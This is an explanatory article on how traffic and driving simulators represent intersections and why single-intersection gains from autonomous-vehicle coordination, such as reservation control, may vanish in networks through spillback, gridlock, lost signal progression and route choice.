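# Simulators for testing autonomous driving across many intersections

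## What traffic and driving simulators represent

A traffic simulator is a computer program that reproduces the movement of vehicles over a road network. Transport planners use it to estimate the effects of a new road, a closed lane or a different signal timing before making the change. Developers of self-driving cars use driving simulators, a related kind of program, to test one car's software in situations that would be dangerous or slow to arrange on a public road. Research on autonomous vehicles at intersections uses both kinds. A typical study proposes a way for vehicles to coordinate with each other or with the signals, simulates it at one or a few intersections, and reports less delay or lower fuel use. Whether the result would hold across a city depends heavily on what the simulator represented, which varies greatly between programs.

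### One car at one intersection

Picture a car that approaches a four-way intersection with traffic lights, waits for a gap in the oncoming stream and turns left.

A macroscopic model represents traffic as a flow, without individual cars. Yedavalli, Kumar and Waddell (2020), in *Microsimulation Analysis for Network Traffic Assignment (MANTA) at Metropolitan-Scale*, compare it to liquid in a pipe. The program tracks the density of traffic on each stretch of road and the flow past it per hour, which equals density times speed. A left turn appears only as a percentage of the flow. Because the model doesn't represent gaps in oncoming traffic, the modeller has to supply the turn's capacity as a number.

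A mesoscopic model groups vehicles into packets and calculates their travel time on each road from how full the road is. It predicts when vehicles will reach the intersection, but not their second-by-second speed or distance to the car in front. It also tends to represent the intersection crudely. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source simulator that normally models traffic in finer detail, has a mesoscopic mode in which vehicles by default jump from the approach road to the exit road without crossing the space between. The developers changed the default in May 2026 so that vehicles crossed the intersection, but reversed the change in June because, according to Eclipse SUMO's *ChangeLog*, the model did not yet propagate traffic jams correctly over short segments.

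A microscopic simulator gives each car a position, speed, lane and destination. The program slows the car behind a queue, moves it into the turning lane and sends it across when the gap in oncoming traffic exceeds a threshold. Vissim, a commercial simulator from PTV Group, uses conflict areas, priority rules and signals to control the crossing. The car is a simple moving shape with no camera, so perception errors such as missing a cyclist occur only if someone programs them in.

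A simulator described as "microscopic" may still model intersections crudely. MANTA, which Yedavalli and colleagues built for the San Francisco Bay Area, moves every vehicle individually but offers two kinds of intersection. Either every intersection has a flashing red light and vehicles enter one at a time in rotation, or every light is green and no vehicle is delayed, so oncoming traffic has no effect on a left-turning car. Yedavalli and colleagues call this treatment simplistic.

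A vehicle simulator such as CARLA, which runs on the Unreal game engine, simulates what the car's sensors would pick up. The software under test receives camera or lidar data, finds the oncoming vehicle in it, plans a path and issues throttle, brake and steering commands. A physics model then computes how the car responds. *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021) lists sensor models, vehicle dynamics and a realistic 3D scene among the requirements for such a tool. Much of CARLA's recent development has gone into the imagery. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced a tool from Nvidia that changes the weather, lighting and architecture of a scene from a text prompt. The simulator does not model city-wide traffic around the left-turning car, so the oncoming vehicles follow simple rules and are not making trips such as a commute.

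The last option is to replay a recorded scene. Waymax, a simulator that Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) built at the self-driving company Waymo and at Google DeepMind, starts from nine-second recordings of real driving. It uses the first second to set the scene and simulates the rest. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians appear as boxes with positions and velocities, without camera images. The oncoming traffic comes from recordings of real traffic, but the scene ends before a car that waits ten seconds at a red light can turn.

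### One time step

Most of the evidence on cooperative control comes from microscopic simulators. Programs differ in the order and the details, but in one step (half a second in MANTA) roughly this happens:

1. The program advances the signals and places newly departing vehicles on their first road, if there is room.
2. For each vehicle it looks up the speed limit, the vehicle in front, the gap and the difference in speed. A red light can stand in as a stationary vehicle at the stop line.
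3. A car-following rule turns those numbers into an acceleration.
4. A lane-changing rule determines whether the vehicle wants another lane, and a gap-acceptance rule whether the spaces ahead and behind in that lane are large enough.
5. Right-of-way rules settle who may enter the intersection.
6. The program updates every speed and position. A vehicle at the end of its road moves to the next road unless that road is full.

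The condition in the last step produces spillback, a queue that fills its road and blocks the intersection upstream.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The best-known rule for the third step is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out and tested on German freeways. MANTA and Waymax both use it. The acceleration of a vehicle is

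$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where

- $\dot v$ is the acceleration, $v$ the vehicle's speed and $v_0$ the speed its driver would like to reach;
- $s$ is the gap to the vehicle in front, bumper to bumper, and $s^*$ the gap the driver wants;
- $\Delta v$ is the vehicle's own speed minus the leader's, so it is positive when the gap is closing;
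- $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking;
- $s_0$ is the gap drivers keep at a standstill, and $T$ the time headway, the extra gap in seconds of travel;
- $\delta$ sets how acceleration fades near the desired speed. Treiber and colleagues use 4.

(The original has one more term in the desired gap, which they set to zero.)

A car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at the same speed. Its driver wants to go 15 m/s, with a desired headway of 1.5 s and a minimum gap of 2 m. The closing term is zero because the speeds are equal, so the desired gap is 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17 m. The speed term is (10/15)⁴ ≈ 0.1975 and the gap term is (17/20)² = 0.7225. Subtracting both from 1 leaves 0.08, so with $a$ = 1 m/s² the car accelerates at 0.08 m/s², too little for a passenger to notice. Half a second later, the car has moved about 5 m and its speed is 10.04 m/s.

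If the leader now drops to 5 m/s, then with $b$ = 2 m/s² the closing term adds 17.7 m to the desired gap and the follower brakes at about 2.2 m/s². This response to the speed difference guarantees that IDM cars never rear-end each other, so the absence of such collisions in a simulation is not evidence of safety.

The headway $T$ deserves particular suspicion because it strongly affects simulated flow. At a steady 10 m/s with $T$ = 1.5 s, the equation gives a gap of about 19 m. Adding 5 m for the car's length, a lane holds 42 vehicles per kilometre and carries roughly 1,500 vehicles an hour. Reducing $T$ to 1 s raises the flow to about 1,960. A researcher who assumes that autonomous vehicles follow at one second therefore gets 30% more flow before adding any cooperative control. Treiber and colleagues set a road's capacity by varying only $T$.

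They also gave every vehicle identical parameters, and noted that matching the data more closely would need different types of driver. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that rules like the IDM capture important aggregate patterns but poorly reproduce how much individual drivers vary and adapt. Vissim instead uses the Wiedemann model, which has many more parameters to calibrate. PTV Group warns in *Häufige Fragen (FAQs) zu PTV Vissim* that accuracy depends on correct geometry, reliable demand data and careful calibration against field data.

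### Demand, routes and the edges of the map

Demand is the set of trips a modeller feeds into the simulation, meaning how many vehicles travel from where to where, and when. Almost nobody observes this directly for a whole city. For the Bay Area, Yedavalli and colleagues took trips between 1,454 zones from the regional transport agency's travel model, picked a random intersection within each zone as the start or end point, and drew departure times from a bell curve centred on 7:30 a.m. The trips did not include buses or heavy trucks. For a single intersection, demand can be just an arrival rate and a turning percentage for each approach.

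In a network, vehicles also need routes. MANTA sends every driver along the shortest path in metres, computed beforehand, so drivers will sit in a jam even when a slightly longer road is empty. It put 0.98% of trips on the Bay Bridge, against 1% in an outside estimate, but this is an easy test because drivers between Oakland and San Francisco have few other ways to cross. In dynamic traffic assignment, a more demanding approach, drivers choose routes based on the travel times that everyone's choices produce. The program simulates the traffic, measures travel times, moves some drivers to faster routes and repeats until few would gain by switching. Rerouting matters for any claim that a change improves an intersection, because the improvement will attract more traffic.

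A simulation also needs boundary conditions, which are assumptions about how vehicles arrive at the edges of the simulated area and whether they can always leave. Treiber and colleagues used measured boundary conditions to simulate freeway sections up to 13 km long. They supplied only the flows and speeds recorded at the two ends, left out data from as many as eight detectors in between, and still reproduced the observed jams qualitatively. Simulations of a single intersection often remove vehicles once they have crossed, so a queue from the next intersection can never back up into the simulated one.

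A simulator's default settings also affect the traffic it represents. Banse (2026), in *Eclipse SUMO 1.27.0 Is Now Available!*, reported that new defaults for a vehicle's starting speed and lane let vehicles enter the network at a "much higher" rate, especially on multi-lane roads. A scenario that relied on the old defaults can therefore put more traffic on the road in the new version, even if its demand file is unchanged. The release also fixed a significant number of errors that had accumulated unnoticed over five years. Because of such changes, anyone who wants to repeat a published result needs to know which version of SUMO produced it.

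### Current platforms

The two big commercial packages remain in active development. PTV Group's *Important changes compared to previous versions* already covers a 2027 edition of Vissim, and Aimsun's *New Release* announced version 26.0.1 of Aimsun Next in August 2026. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' *CityFlow* (2019) introduced the CityFlow simulator for reinforcement learning, in which a signal controller improves by trial and error over a very large number of simulated runs. But its repository had no commits in the year to November 2026 and had 47 open issues, according to ecosyste.ms' *CityFlow*. CARLA's *Downloads* lists the September 2025 version as the latest release, alongside automated development builds. Waymo Research's *Waymax* tells users to install from the main code branch, so it is unclear how well the simulator is maintained.

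| Platform | What it moves | What it omits | Maintained in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Individual vehicles, public transport, pedestrians; a coarser mesoscopic mode | Camera and lidar images, detailed vehicle physics | Yes, version 1.27.1 in June |
| Vissim | Individual vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | Camera and lidar images, detailed vehicle physics | Yes |
| Aimsun Next | Individual vehicles, or flows in macroscopic experiments | Camera and lidar images, detailed vehicle physics | Yes, version 26.0.1 in August |
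| CityFlow | Individual vehicles on signal-controlled networks | Camera and lidar images, detailed vehicle physics | No recent commits |
| CARLA | One or a few detailed vehicles among rule-based traffic | City-wide demand and route choice, unless joined to a traffic simulator | Development builds; last release in 2025 |
| Waymax | Boxes for the road users in a recorded scene | Sensor images, trips longer than the recording | Unclear |

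### Closed loop, cooperative control and penetration rate

A test is closed-loop if the controller's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, the controller only predicts what a recorded driver did, and its mistakes don't affect what happens next. Rahmani and colleagues report mounting evidence that open-loop scores correlate poorly with the quality of closed-loop simulation.

A simulator can close the loop for the car under test while the vehicles around it only replay recorded paths. If the car brakes where the recorded driver did not, its own position changes, but a replayed vehicle behind it will keep going and drive straight through it. Waymax can replace the replayed vehicles with IDM ones that brake, though they still follow their recorded paths. This is a serious restriction for cooperative control, where the effect on other drivers is most of what researchers want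 to measure. Traffic that reacts creates a different risk. Fu and colleagues found that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulated drivers around them.

Three kinds of cooperative control are common in this research. In reservation control, each autonomous vehicle reserves space and time in the intersection before entering. Eco-driving adjusts a vehicle's speed as it approaches a signal to reduce stops, fuel use and emissions. Autonomous vehicles can also regulate mixed traffic by driving in ways that smooth the movement of the human drivers behind them.

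Eco-driving and intersections without traffic lights need very different penetration rates, meaning the share of vehicles that are autonomous or under the tested control. A single car can practise eco-driving, while *Teaching Cars to Drive* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) assumes a rate of 100% for intersections without traffic lights. At low rates, a city-wide average hides considerable local variation. If 10% of vehicles are controlled and they mix at random with the rest, about 43% of eight-car queues at red lights will contain no controlled vehicle.

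## Simulation experiments at a single intersection

In the best-known experiment on reservation control, Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated a single crossroads and replaced its traffic light with a program that handles bookings from approaching cars on a first-come, first-served basis (*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*). A survey by Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, found that most designs had adopted this rule.

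### How a reservation works

The program divides the crossing area into a square grid of tiles and keeps a record of which car holds which tile at what time. A booking then goes as follows:

1. The approaching car estimates when and how fast it will reach the intersection. It sends a request with those figures, its lane, its intended turn, its size and its acceleration limits.
2. The program simulates the car's path across the grid and notes which tiles the car would cover at each moment, including a small safety margin.
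3. It tries the path twice, first with the car accelerating as hard as it can up to its maximum speed, then at constant speed. For cars arriving slower than 10 m/s it skips the second attempt, because a slow car would hold its tiles for too long.
4. If another car already holds a needed tile at the needed time on both attempts, the program rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that tells the car how to accelerate while crossing.
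5. A rejected car slows down and asks again after a short wait, at most half a second. It may not enter without a reservation. A car that can't keep to its booked time cancels and makes a new request.

In a small example intersection, there is one lane in each direction and a two-by-two grid of tiles. Each tile is 4 m wide, every car is 4 m long and drives at 20 m/s, and there are no safety margins. Traffic keeps to the right, so a northbound car crosses the two eastern tiles and a westbound car crosses the two northern ones, with both using the north-east tile.

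| Request | Reaches the intersection at | Tiles needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, northbound | 5.0 s | South-east 5.0–5.4 s, north-east 5.2–5.6 s | Accepted |
| Car B, westbound | 5.3 s | North-east 5.3–5.7 s, north-west 5.5–5.9 s | Rejected: A holds the north-east tile until 5.6 s |
| Car C, southbound | 5.1 s | North-west 5.1–5.5 s, south-west 5.3–5.7 s | Accepted |
| Car B, second request | 5.6 s | North-east 5.6–6.0 s, north-west 5.8–6.2 s | Accepted |

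If B was 60 m away when it sent its first request, it has to cover that distance in 3.3 seconds instead of 3. It slows briefly, returns to 20 m/s and crosses just behind A, 0.3 seconds late. C sends its request after B but crosses before it. As Zhong and colleagues point out, first come, first served does not strictly preserve the order of requests.

Dresner and Stone add a time buffer around each reservation because real cars need margins. The buffer is longer on tiles at the edge of the grid so that cars leave with a safe following distance. In a two-by-two grid, every tile is an edge tile, so the longer buffer would rule out the close crossing in the example. Their full version uses a 24-by-24 grid.

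Several of the rules exist because early versions failed. The prototype did not let cars accelerate inside the intersection, so a car that had slowed down while waiting for a booking crossed slowly, held its tiles longer and made the next car slow down even more. With the whole intersection as a single tile, these growing delays ended in deadlock at about 0.65 vehicles a second. Cars further back in a queue also booked the space that the front car needed. Dresner and Stone fixed this by making the program refuse requests from further back in a lane once it had turned down a car nearer the front.

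They also found that a finer grid can increase delays. With two lanes in each direction, a three-by-three grid produced longer delays than a two-by-two grid, and a five-by-five grid longer delays than a four-by-four grid. An odd number of rows leaves a middle row that cars travelling in opposite directions both need, although their paths never cross. Single-intersection experiments are good at isolating such effects. Here only the grid changed, so the cause was easy to find. In a simulated city, where routes and queues also change from run to run, the same effect could easily be mistaken for noise.

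### Delay compared with signals and stop signs

Dresner and Stone define delay as the time a car took minus the time it would have taken at the speed limit over the same distance. Turning cars have to slow down even without other traffic, so their delay is never zero. To find the lowest possible average delay, Dresner and Stone switched off the cars' ability to detect each other and ran a control policy that accepts every request, so cars drove straight through one another.

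| Control | Intersection | Traffic, all approaches together | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservations, 2 × 2 grid | One lane each way, no turns | 1 vehicle/s | Under 0.1 s |
| Signals with cycles of 10, 30 or 50 s | One lane each way, no turns | 1 vehicle/s | Over capacity, queues keep growing |
| Reservations, 24 × 24 grid | Three lanes each way, 10% of cars turn | Up to about 2.5 vehicles/s | At most about 0.35 s |
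| Stop sign | Three lanes each way, 10% of cars turn | Light | About 3 s above the floor |

Dresner and Stone summarize the result as a two-order-of-magnitude reduction in delay. At least the direction of the result is credible. One vehicle a second is 900 an hour in each of the four lanes. According to Zhong and colleagues, a lane at a signal discharges 1,700 to 1,900 vehicles an hour while the light is green. If two crossing streets share the time equally and lose some of it to yellow and all-red intervals, neither can serve 900 vehicles an hour per lane.

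The size of the gain is harder to trust. The signal delays come from the prototype with one lane and no turns. When Dresner and Stone tested the full system on three lanes with turning cars, they compared it with the lowest signal delay from the earlier experiment instead of running signals on the new layout. The speed limit in both experiments was 25 m/s (90 km/h), which is fast for a city street and makes every stop add more delay. On the other hand, the stop sign performed better than it would with human drivers, because a computer decided more precisely than they would when each stopped car could go.

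The simulation also put a ceiling on the measured signal delay, an error that favours the signals. Once a queue reached the edge of the simulated area, the program had no room for new cars and stopped creating them. The missing cars added nothing to the measured delay, so the signal curves flatten out at high traffic, when the real delay would keep rising. Dresner and Stone recognise this and use only the point where the delay rises sharply, which marks the most traffic each signal can handle.

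Human drivers can't send requests, so for mixed traffic the simulated intersection kept its traffic lights and let autonomous cars reserve a path through on red. Average delay fell as the share of autonomous cars rose, but it fell sharply only when fewer than 10% of drivers were human and the green light went to one lane at a time. At 5% human drivers, those drivers waited longer in light traffic than they would have at an ordinary signal. This ordinary signal gave green to one approach at a time, so northbound and southbound traffic never moved together, which makes it a weak baseline for a busy intersection with few left turns.

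### Crashes inside the intersection

Reservation control depends on cars narrowly missing each other, so cars in the intersection follow their reservations and ignore what would otherwise look like an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone therefore simulated a car suddenly stopping in the middle of the intersection. Any car that touched it also stopped immediately and became an obstacle.

With six lanes in each direction and only autonomous cars, an average of 91 vehicles crashed within a minute if the program did not respond to the first crash. The average fell to 3.2 if the program stopped granting reservations as soon as the first car crashed, and to 1.8 if it also broadcast a warning that every car received. These figures assume the program detects the crash instantly. When Dresner and Stone delayed detection by five seconds, about as many cars crashed as when none received the warning.

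A simulator suits this test because it can record every contact between vehicles. A researcher can also repeat the crash at random points in the intersection until the averages settle, which nobody could do on a road. Dresner and Stone estimate that such a system would reduce collisions at intersections by over 80%, but only part of that estimate comes from the simulator. They start from a US report that attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error and assume that autonomous cars make none of those errors. The remaining 5%, multiplied by 3.23 vehicles per incident, comes to about 16% of today's total. The estimate depends on the assumption of error-free driving, which the simulation did not test.

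### Booking single cars or releasing groups

A traffic light also separates conflicting vehicles, but in groups. Whether it is better to schedule cars one by one depends on the amount of traffic and what the researcher measures.

Fajardo and colleagues, whose experiment Zhong and colleagues summarise, found that first-come-first-served reservations clearly beat a signal at low, medium and high volumes. Zhang and Cassandras found a more mixed result when they compared signals with first-come-first-served control in which each car also calculates its own most energy-efficient approach. Above about 750 vehicles per lane per hour, this control still reduced delay but no longer saved energy relative to signals, even with every vehicle automated. In traffic that dense, nearly every car has to slow down or stop to open a gap for the crossing stream.

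The two findings are compatible, but they show a gap in Dresner and Stone's results. Their main test measured delay, not fuel, and its heaviest traffic was about 2.5 vehicles a second over twelve lanes, an average of 750 vehicles per lane per hour. The test therefore didn't cover traffic much above the level at which Zhang and Cassandras found that the energy advantage disappears.

Some later designs drop the queue of requests. Elhenawy and colleagues treated the north–south and east–west streams as two players in a game, each trying to minimise its own delay by speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. A central program calculated the equilibrium, the pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only its own, and sent it to the cars. Compared with an all-way stop, this cut travel time by 49% and delay by 89%. Almost any coordination would beat an all-way stop, though,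 because it makes every car halt even if the intersection is empty.

Weak baselines are common in this literature. In Zhong and colleagues' survey, 46% of the baselines were fixed-time signals that had not been tuned to the traffic they served. Another 23% were first-come-first-served reservations, and 8% were all-way stops. Reported results ranged from slightly worse than the baseline to a reduction in delay of nearly 100%, with the largest improvements in light traffic and without lane changes. A properly timed signal can perform much better than an untuned one at medium or high demand, so some of the reported improvement probably comes from poor signal timing in the baselines.

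### A learned controller at the roadside

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, train a computer to coordinate automated cars among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The computer sits in a roadside unit, a box with its own lidar beside the intersection, and takes control of the automated cars as they approach. The lidar lets it react to a pedestrian whom a building hides from the cars.

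The controller first learned from recorded driving at real intersections, with a penalty for straying from what the human drivers did. It then practised by trial and error in CARLA, on a replica of an intersection at the Institute of Science Tokyo. It earned 100 points when all automated cars reached their destinations and lost 50 for a collision, with smaller adjustments for progress, smoothness and time to collision. Learning from recorded driving first sped up the practice stage, which settled after about 250 runs, compared with more than 800 for a simpler controller that started from scratch.

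Yu and colleagues then tested the controller in what they call a multi-intersection evaluation. It covers three sites in different prefectures of Japan:

- a signalised intersection in Fukuoka where three lanes merge into two;
- a ramp without signals in Hyogo that joins a fast road;
- a T-junction without signals in Tokushima.

Each site was rebuilt in CARLA from Google Street View and run as a separate scenario. No car drives from one site to another, so the evaluation consists of three single-intersection tests. These can show whether the controller copes with layouts it did not train on, but not what happens when traffic from one intersection reaches the next.

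Each scenario had 20 vehicles, six of them automated, plus randomly generated pedestrians, and ran until automated cars had crossed 2,000 times. At all three sites, the roadside controller had the shortest average travel time, the fewest conflicts and the gentlest braking. Yu and colleagues present these results as curves and do not state the size of the gains. They conclude that the simulations confirm the system's scalability and its throughput when a high share of vehicles is automated. The simulations as described can't support either claim, because every scenario had 20 vehicles and only 30% of them were automated.

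The comparison in CARLA also mixes two advantages of the roadside controller, which had a full view of the road and could coordinate the cars. One set of rival cars ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, and each relied on its own view, so it's unclear which advantage mattered more.

A campus trial separated them better, because the competing method also received the roadside unit's view but let each car plan for itself. With coordination, the cars stopped 8.5 m from a pedestrian instead of 3.2 m and got through in 12.1 seconds instead of 15.2. Only one of the two cars was real. The other was simulated on the roadside computer, which made the scenario safe and easy to repeat but leaves open how two physical cars would have behaved.

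The trial also provides a check on the simulation's timing. In CARLA, Yu and colleagues applied a fixed 50-millisecond delay for sending data and making a decision, and those two steps together took about as long in the campus trial. But sensing took another 29 milliseconds and the car's physical response about 100, for a total of roughly 180. A car at 10 m/s travels 0.5 m in 50 milliseconds and 1.8 m in 180.

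### Assumptions these experiments share

The designs differ a great deal, but most of them simplify the world around the intersection in similar ways.

- Cars arrive at random. Dresner and Stone create them independently of each other, with equal probability from every direction. In a city, the signal upstream releases cars in bunches, and two bunches can reach the intersection at once from crossing streets. Yu and colleagues hold the number of vehicles steady instead, so a slow controller never faces a growing queue.
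- Cars can always leave. Dresner and Stone rule out spillback by deleting each car at the edge of a map 250 m across, which at the speed limit is about five seconds beyond the intersection.
- Demand and routes are fixed. In the main three-lane test a car turns with a probability of 10%, however long the wait, and no driver switches to this route because it has become faster. Cars also start in the correct lane. This affected one result directly. Letting cars turn from any lane slightly increased delay, but Dresner and Stone warn that the comparison may mislead, because they did not simulate the lane changes that turning lanes require.
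- Communication works. A lost message in the reservation protocol should cost only time, since a car without a confirmation does not enter. Dresner and Stone argue this from the design of the protocol. They varied the loss of emergency warnings in the crash tests but not the loss of ordinary requests in the delay tests. In Yu and colleagues' simulation every message takes the same time.
- The computer has as long as it needs. Zhong and colleagues found no study that set a deadline for calculating the crossing order. One design by Bichiou and Rakha took up to five minutes to find the best paths for four vehicles. The simulated cars can wait for that, because the clock stops while the program calculates.

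Assuming free exits and perfect messages makes the new control look better than it is. Bunched arrivals could make it perform worse or better, depending on whether the bunches from crossing streets arrive together or alternate. No standard correction can therefore turn a single-intersection result into a figure for a city.

### How common single-intersection tests are

Zhong and colleagues found that few studies of signal-free intersection control dealt with coordination between intersections, even along one corridor. Simulations of a single intersection also varied widely in scale. Traffic engineers typically simulated thousands of vehicles an hour and every turning movement, with 4,000 vehicles in the largest tests. Control engineers modelled vehicle motion more carefully but simulated as few as seven vehicles, sometimes on just two straight paths.

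*Data-driven generalized perimeter control* (Rimoldi, Cenedese and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper on signal control across Zürich, states that about 77% of papers in the field use simulation and that most works focus on isolated intersections or regular grids. The 77% is the share of papers that use simulation, not the share that test a single intersection.

The 77% comes from an earlier survey and measures a different quantity, the share of signal-timing papers that used a microscopic simulator in some form. *State-of-art review of traffic signal control methods*, by Qadri, Gökçe and Öner, found that share to be about 77% among the papers it reviewed from January 2015 to January 2020. The figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the survey included microscopic simulation among its search terms and excluded papers on macroscopic and mesoscopic simulation. It also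 excluded studies of connected vehicles, so the percentage does not cover reservation control or roadside units.

Rimoldi and colleagues support the claim that most works use isolated intersections or grids with five examples of each, but they give no percentage. The claim fits what Zhong and colleagues found for signal-free control and is probably right. But it is a judgement by researchers who know the literature, and the 77% figure should not be attached to it.

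## Why a gain at one intersection can vanish in a network

Most single-intersection tests ignore what happens to a car after it crosses. In a city, the car joins another queue, perhaps at a bad time, and its driver may have chosen this route because the crossing was quick. Any of these effects can cancel a real gain measured at a single intersection. Most of them appear with only two intersections and a few dozen cars.

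### Spillback

A single-lane road 150 m long between two intersections holds 20 cars, given SUMO's default car length of 5 m and gap of 2.5 m. *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Gregoire, Qian and colleagues, 2013) uses the same values to calculate storage. In this example, the upstream intersection sends in 600 cars an hour and the downstream one lets out 600.

A new controller upstream raises the inflow to 900 cars an hour. The road gains 300 cars an hour, or five a minute, so if it starts empty, it fills in four minutes. After that, a car can enter only when another leaves, so the inflow drops back to 600. Over the first hour, the upstream intersection passes 620 cars instead of 600, and the extra 20 are standing in the queue.

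A simulation that deletes cars once they have crossed would keep recording 900 an hour, a gain of 50%. An experiment that splits a city into separate intersections and adds up the results would record the same gain. A short simulation can mislead even if it includes both intersections, because after ten minutes the upstream count is still 20% higher than before.

The full road can also leave other drivers worse off than before. If a car enters the intersection and finds no room on the far side, it blocks the cross street. Cars waiting to enter the full road also hold up drivers behind them in the same lane who want to turn onto an empty road.

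### Gridlock

Four such roads can form a one-way loop around a city block, with 20 cars on each. If the front car on every road is waiting to continue around the block, none of the 80 cars can move, including a car second in line whose route leaves the loop by an empty street.

*Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks* (Li and Jabari, 2018) examines a gridlocked network in which every car needs a road that is already full. No signal policy can serve any positive arrival rate there, and the only remedy is to re-route vehicles. Reservations would not help either, because there is no free space to book.

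A full ring isn't stuck as long as one front car wants to leave it. If half the drivers want to stay on the ring, the chance that all four front cars do is 1 in 16. But whenever a front car drives off, another takes its place, and if new arrivals keep the roads full, eventually all four will want to stay and the ring will be stuck. A controller that sends cars into the ring faster therefore makes gridlock more likely, however well it performs at its own intersection.

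### Side roads that cross main roads

*Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) constructs three small examples in which first-come-first-served reservations do worse than traffic signals. *Modeling and Optimizing Network Infrastructure for Autonomous Vehicles* (Levin, 2017) gives the full numbers.

One example needs only a single intersection, where a three-lane arterial (a main through road) that can carry 3,600 cars an hour crosses a one-lane local road that can carry 1,200. In each six-second step, the intersection can pass six arterial cars, two local cars, or a mix such as three arterial cars and one local car. Six cars arrive on the arterial and two on the local road in each of the first two steps, and no more arrive after that.

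A signal that stays green for the arterial lets the 12 arterial cars through without delay and then releases the four local cars, each 12 seconds late, for a total delay of 48 seconds. A first-come, first-served rule lets three arterial cars and one local car through in every step. Four cars cross without waiting, eight wait six seconds and four wait 12, for a total of 96 seconds. The local drivers wait less on average than at the signal, but each of them takes capacity that three arterial cars could have used.

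The example assumes unequal roads, a short burst of traffic above capacity, and a signal that gives green to the right road first and loses no time in changing. The lost time matters little, since four seconds of yellow would add 16 seconds to the signal's total and leave it well below 96. The unequal roads matter more. Levin points out that Fajardo and colleagues, whose results favoured reservations, studied only intersections where every approach had the same capacity and number of lanes.

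### Loss of signal progression

Engineers time the signals along a main road so that cars released by one green reach the next signal as it turns green. Suppose two signals have 60-second cycles, half of them green, and the drive between them takes 20 seconds. If the second turns green 20 seconds after the first, cars released by the first don't have to stop at the second. In the other direction, the first cars to leave the second signal reach the other one ten seconds into its red and wait another 20 seconds. Rey and Levin (2018) note in *Blue Phase* that complete two-way coordination can be impossible even on a grid.

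If a new controller at the first intersection saves every car five seconds there but releases cars at irregular times, they reach the second signal at random points in its cycle. Half of them meet a red light and wait 15 seconds on average, so the average wait across all cars rises from zero to 7.5 seconds. The average trip takes 2.5 seconds longer, although a test at the first intersection alone would correctly show a saving.

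Levin and his co-authors show that intersection reservations can cause the same kind of loss. In their example, six cars set out along an arterial at time zero, pass intersection A after 12 seconds and reach intersection B after 24. Two cars set out on a side road six seconds later and also reach B at 24 seconds. Signals timed for the arterial let the six cars through and hold the two side-road cars for six seconds each, a total delay of 12 seconds.

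Under a reservation system, a car can book a slot at an intersection only once it is on the road leading there. The side-road cars enter their road to B at six seconds and book a slot immediately. The arterial cars can't book B until they have passed A, at 12 seconds, and by then the slot is taken. As a result, six cars wait six seconds each, or 36 seconds in total.

This result depends on the booking rule and on a program that grants requests without allowing for cars that have not yet contacted it. Levin defends the rule by arguing that a pedestrian at A might delay a car, or the car might change its route. The program could wait a few seconds before answering, but cars on a longer side road would have a longer head start. Cancelling a granted booking would complicate the protocol and could introduce new dangers.

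### Route choice

Drivers also respond to a faster intersection, and this effect is the hardest to see when looking only at that intersection. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's trip longer, in a paper translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005).

In a common textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The roads Start–A and B–End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars using that road. The roads A–End and Start–B each take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. Drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

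Then a road opens from A to B that takes practically no time. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, Start–A takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than Start–B, which takes 45. B–End is faster than A–End for the same reason. Everyone therefore drives Start–A–B–End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either old route would now take 85 minutes.

A faster intersection can have the same effect as the new road. Suppose the link from A to B had existed all along, with a 25-minute wait at a signal. Nobody would have gained by using it. A controller that removed the wait would cost every driver 15 minutes. (Dividing all the times by ten makes the wait more plausible and changes nothing else.)

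The arithmetic assumes that travel time depends only on how many cars use a road, and it leaves out queues that build up and take up space. *A paradox in dynamic traffic assignment*, by Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Arem, points out that the paradox changes in models with dynamic queues. The 15-minute figure therefore shows that such a loss is possible, but not how large it is likely to be in a city.

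Carlos Daganzo's paradox does depend on queues. As Levin describes it, a queue forms before a fork, and drivers who get through the queue choose the route that is worst for the network. Adding capacity can cause this. For example, suppose the 150 m road is the short route to a destination, with a detour that takes 85 seconds, and 1,200 cars an hour arrive at the fork.

- **The short road lets out 600 cars an hour.** Each car on it adds six seconds to the trip. Once about 14 cars are queuing there, the short way takes as long as the detour, and the other 600 drivers use the detour. All 1,200 cars an hour get through.
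- **The short road lets out 900 cars an hour.** Each car now adds only four seconds. Even with 20 cars on it, the short road takes 80 seconds and still beats the detour. Nobody takes the detour, the queue spills back past the fork, and 900 cars an hour get through.

Raising one road's capacity by half has cut the network's flow by a quarter.

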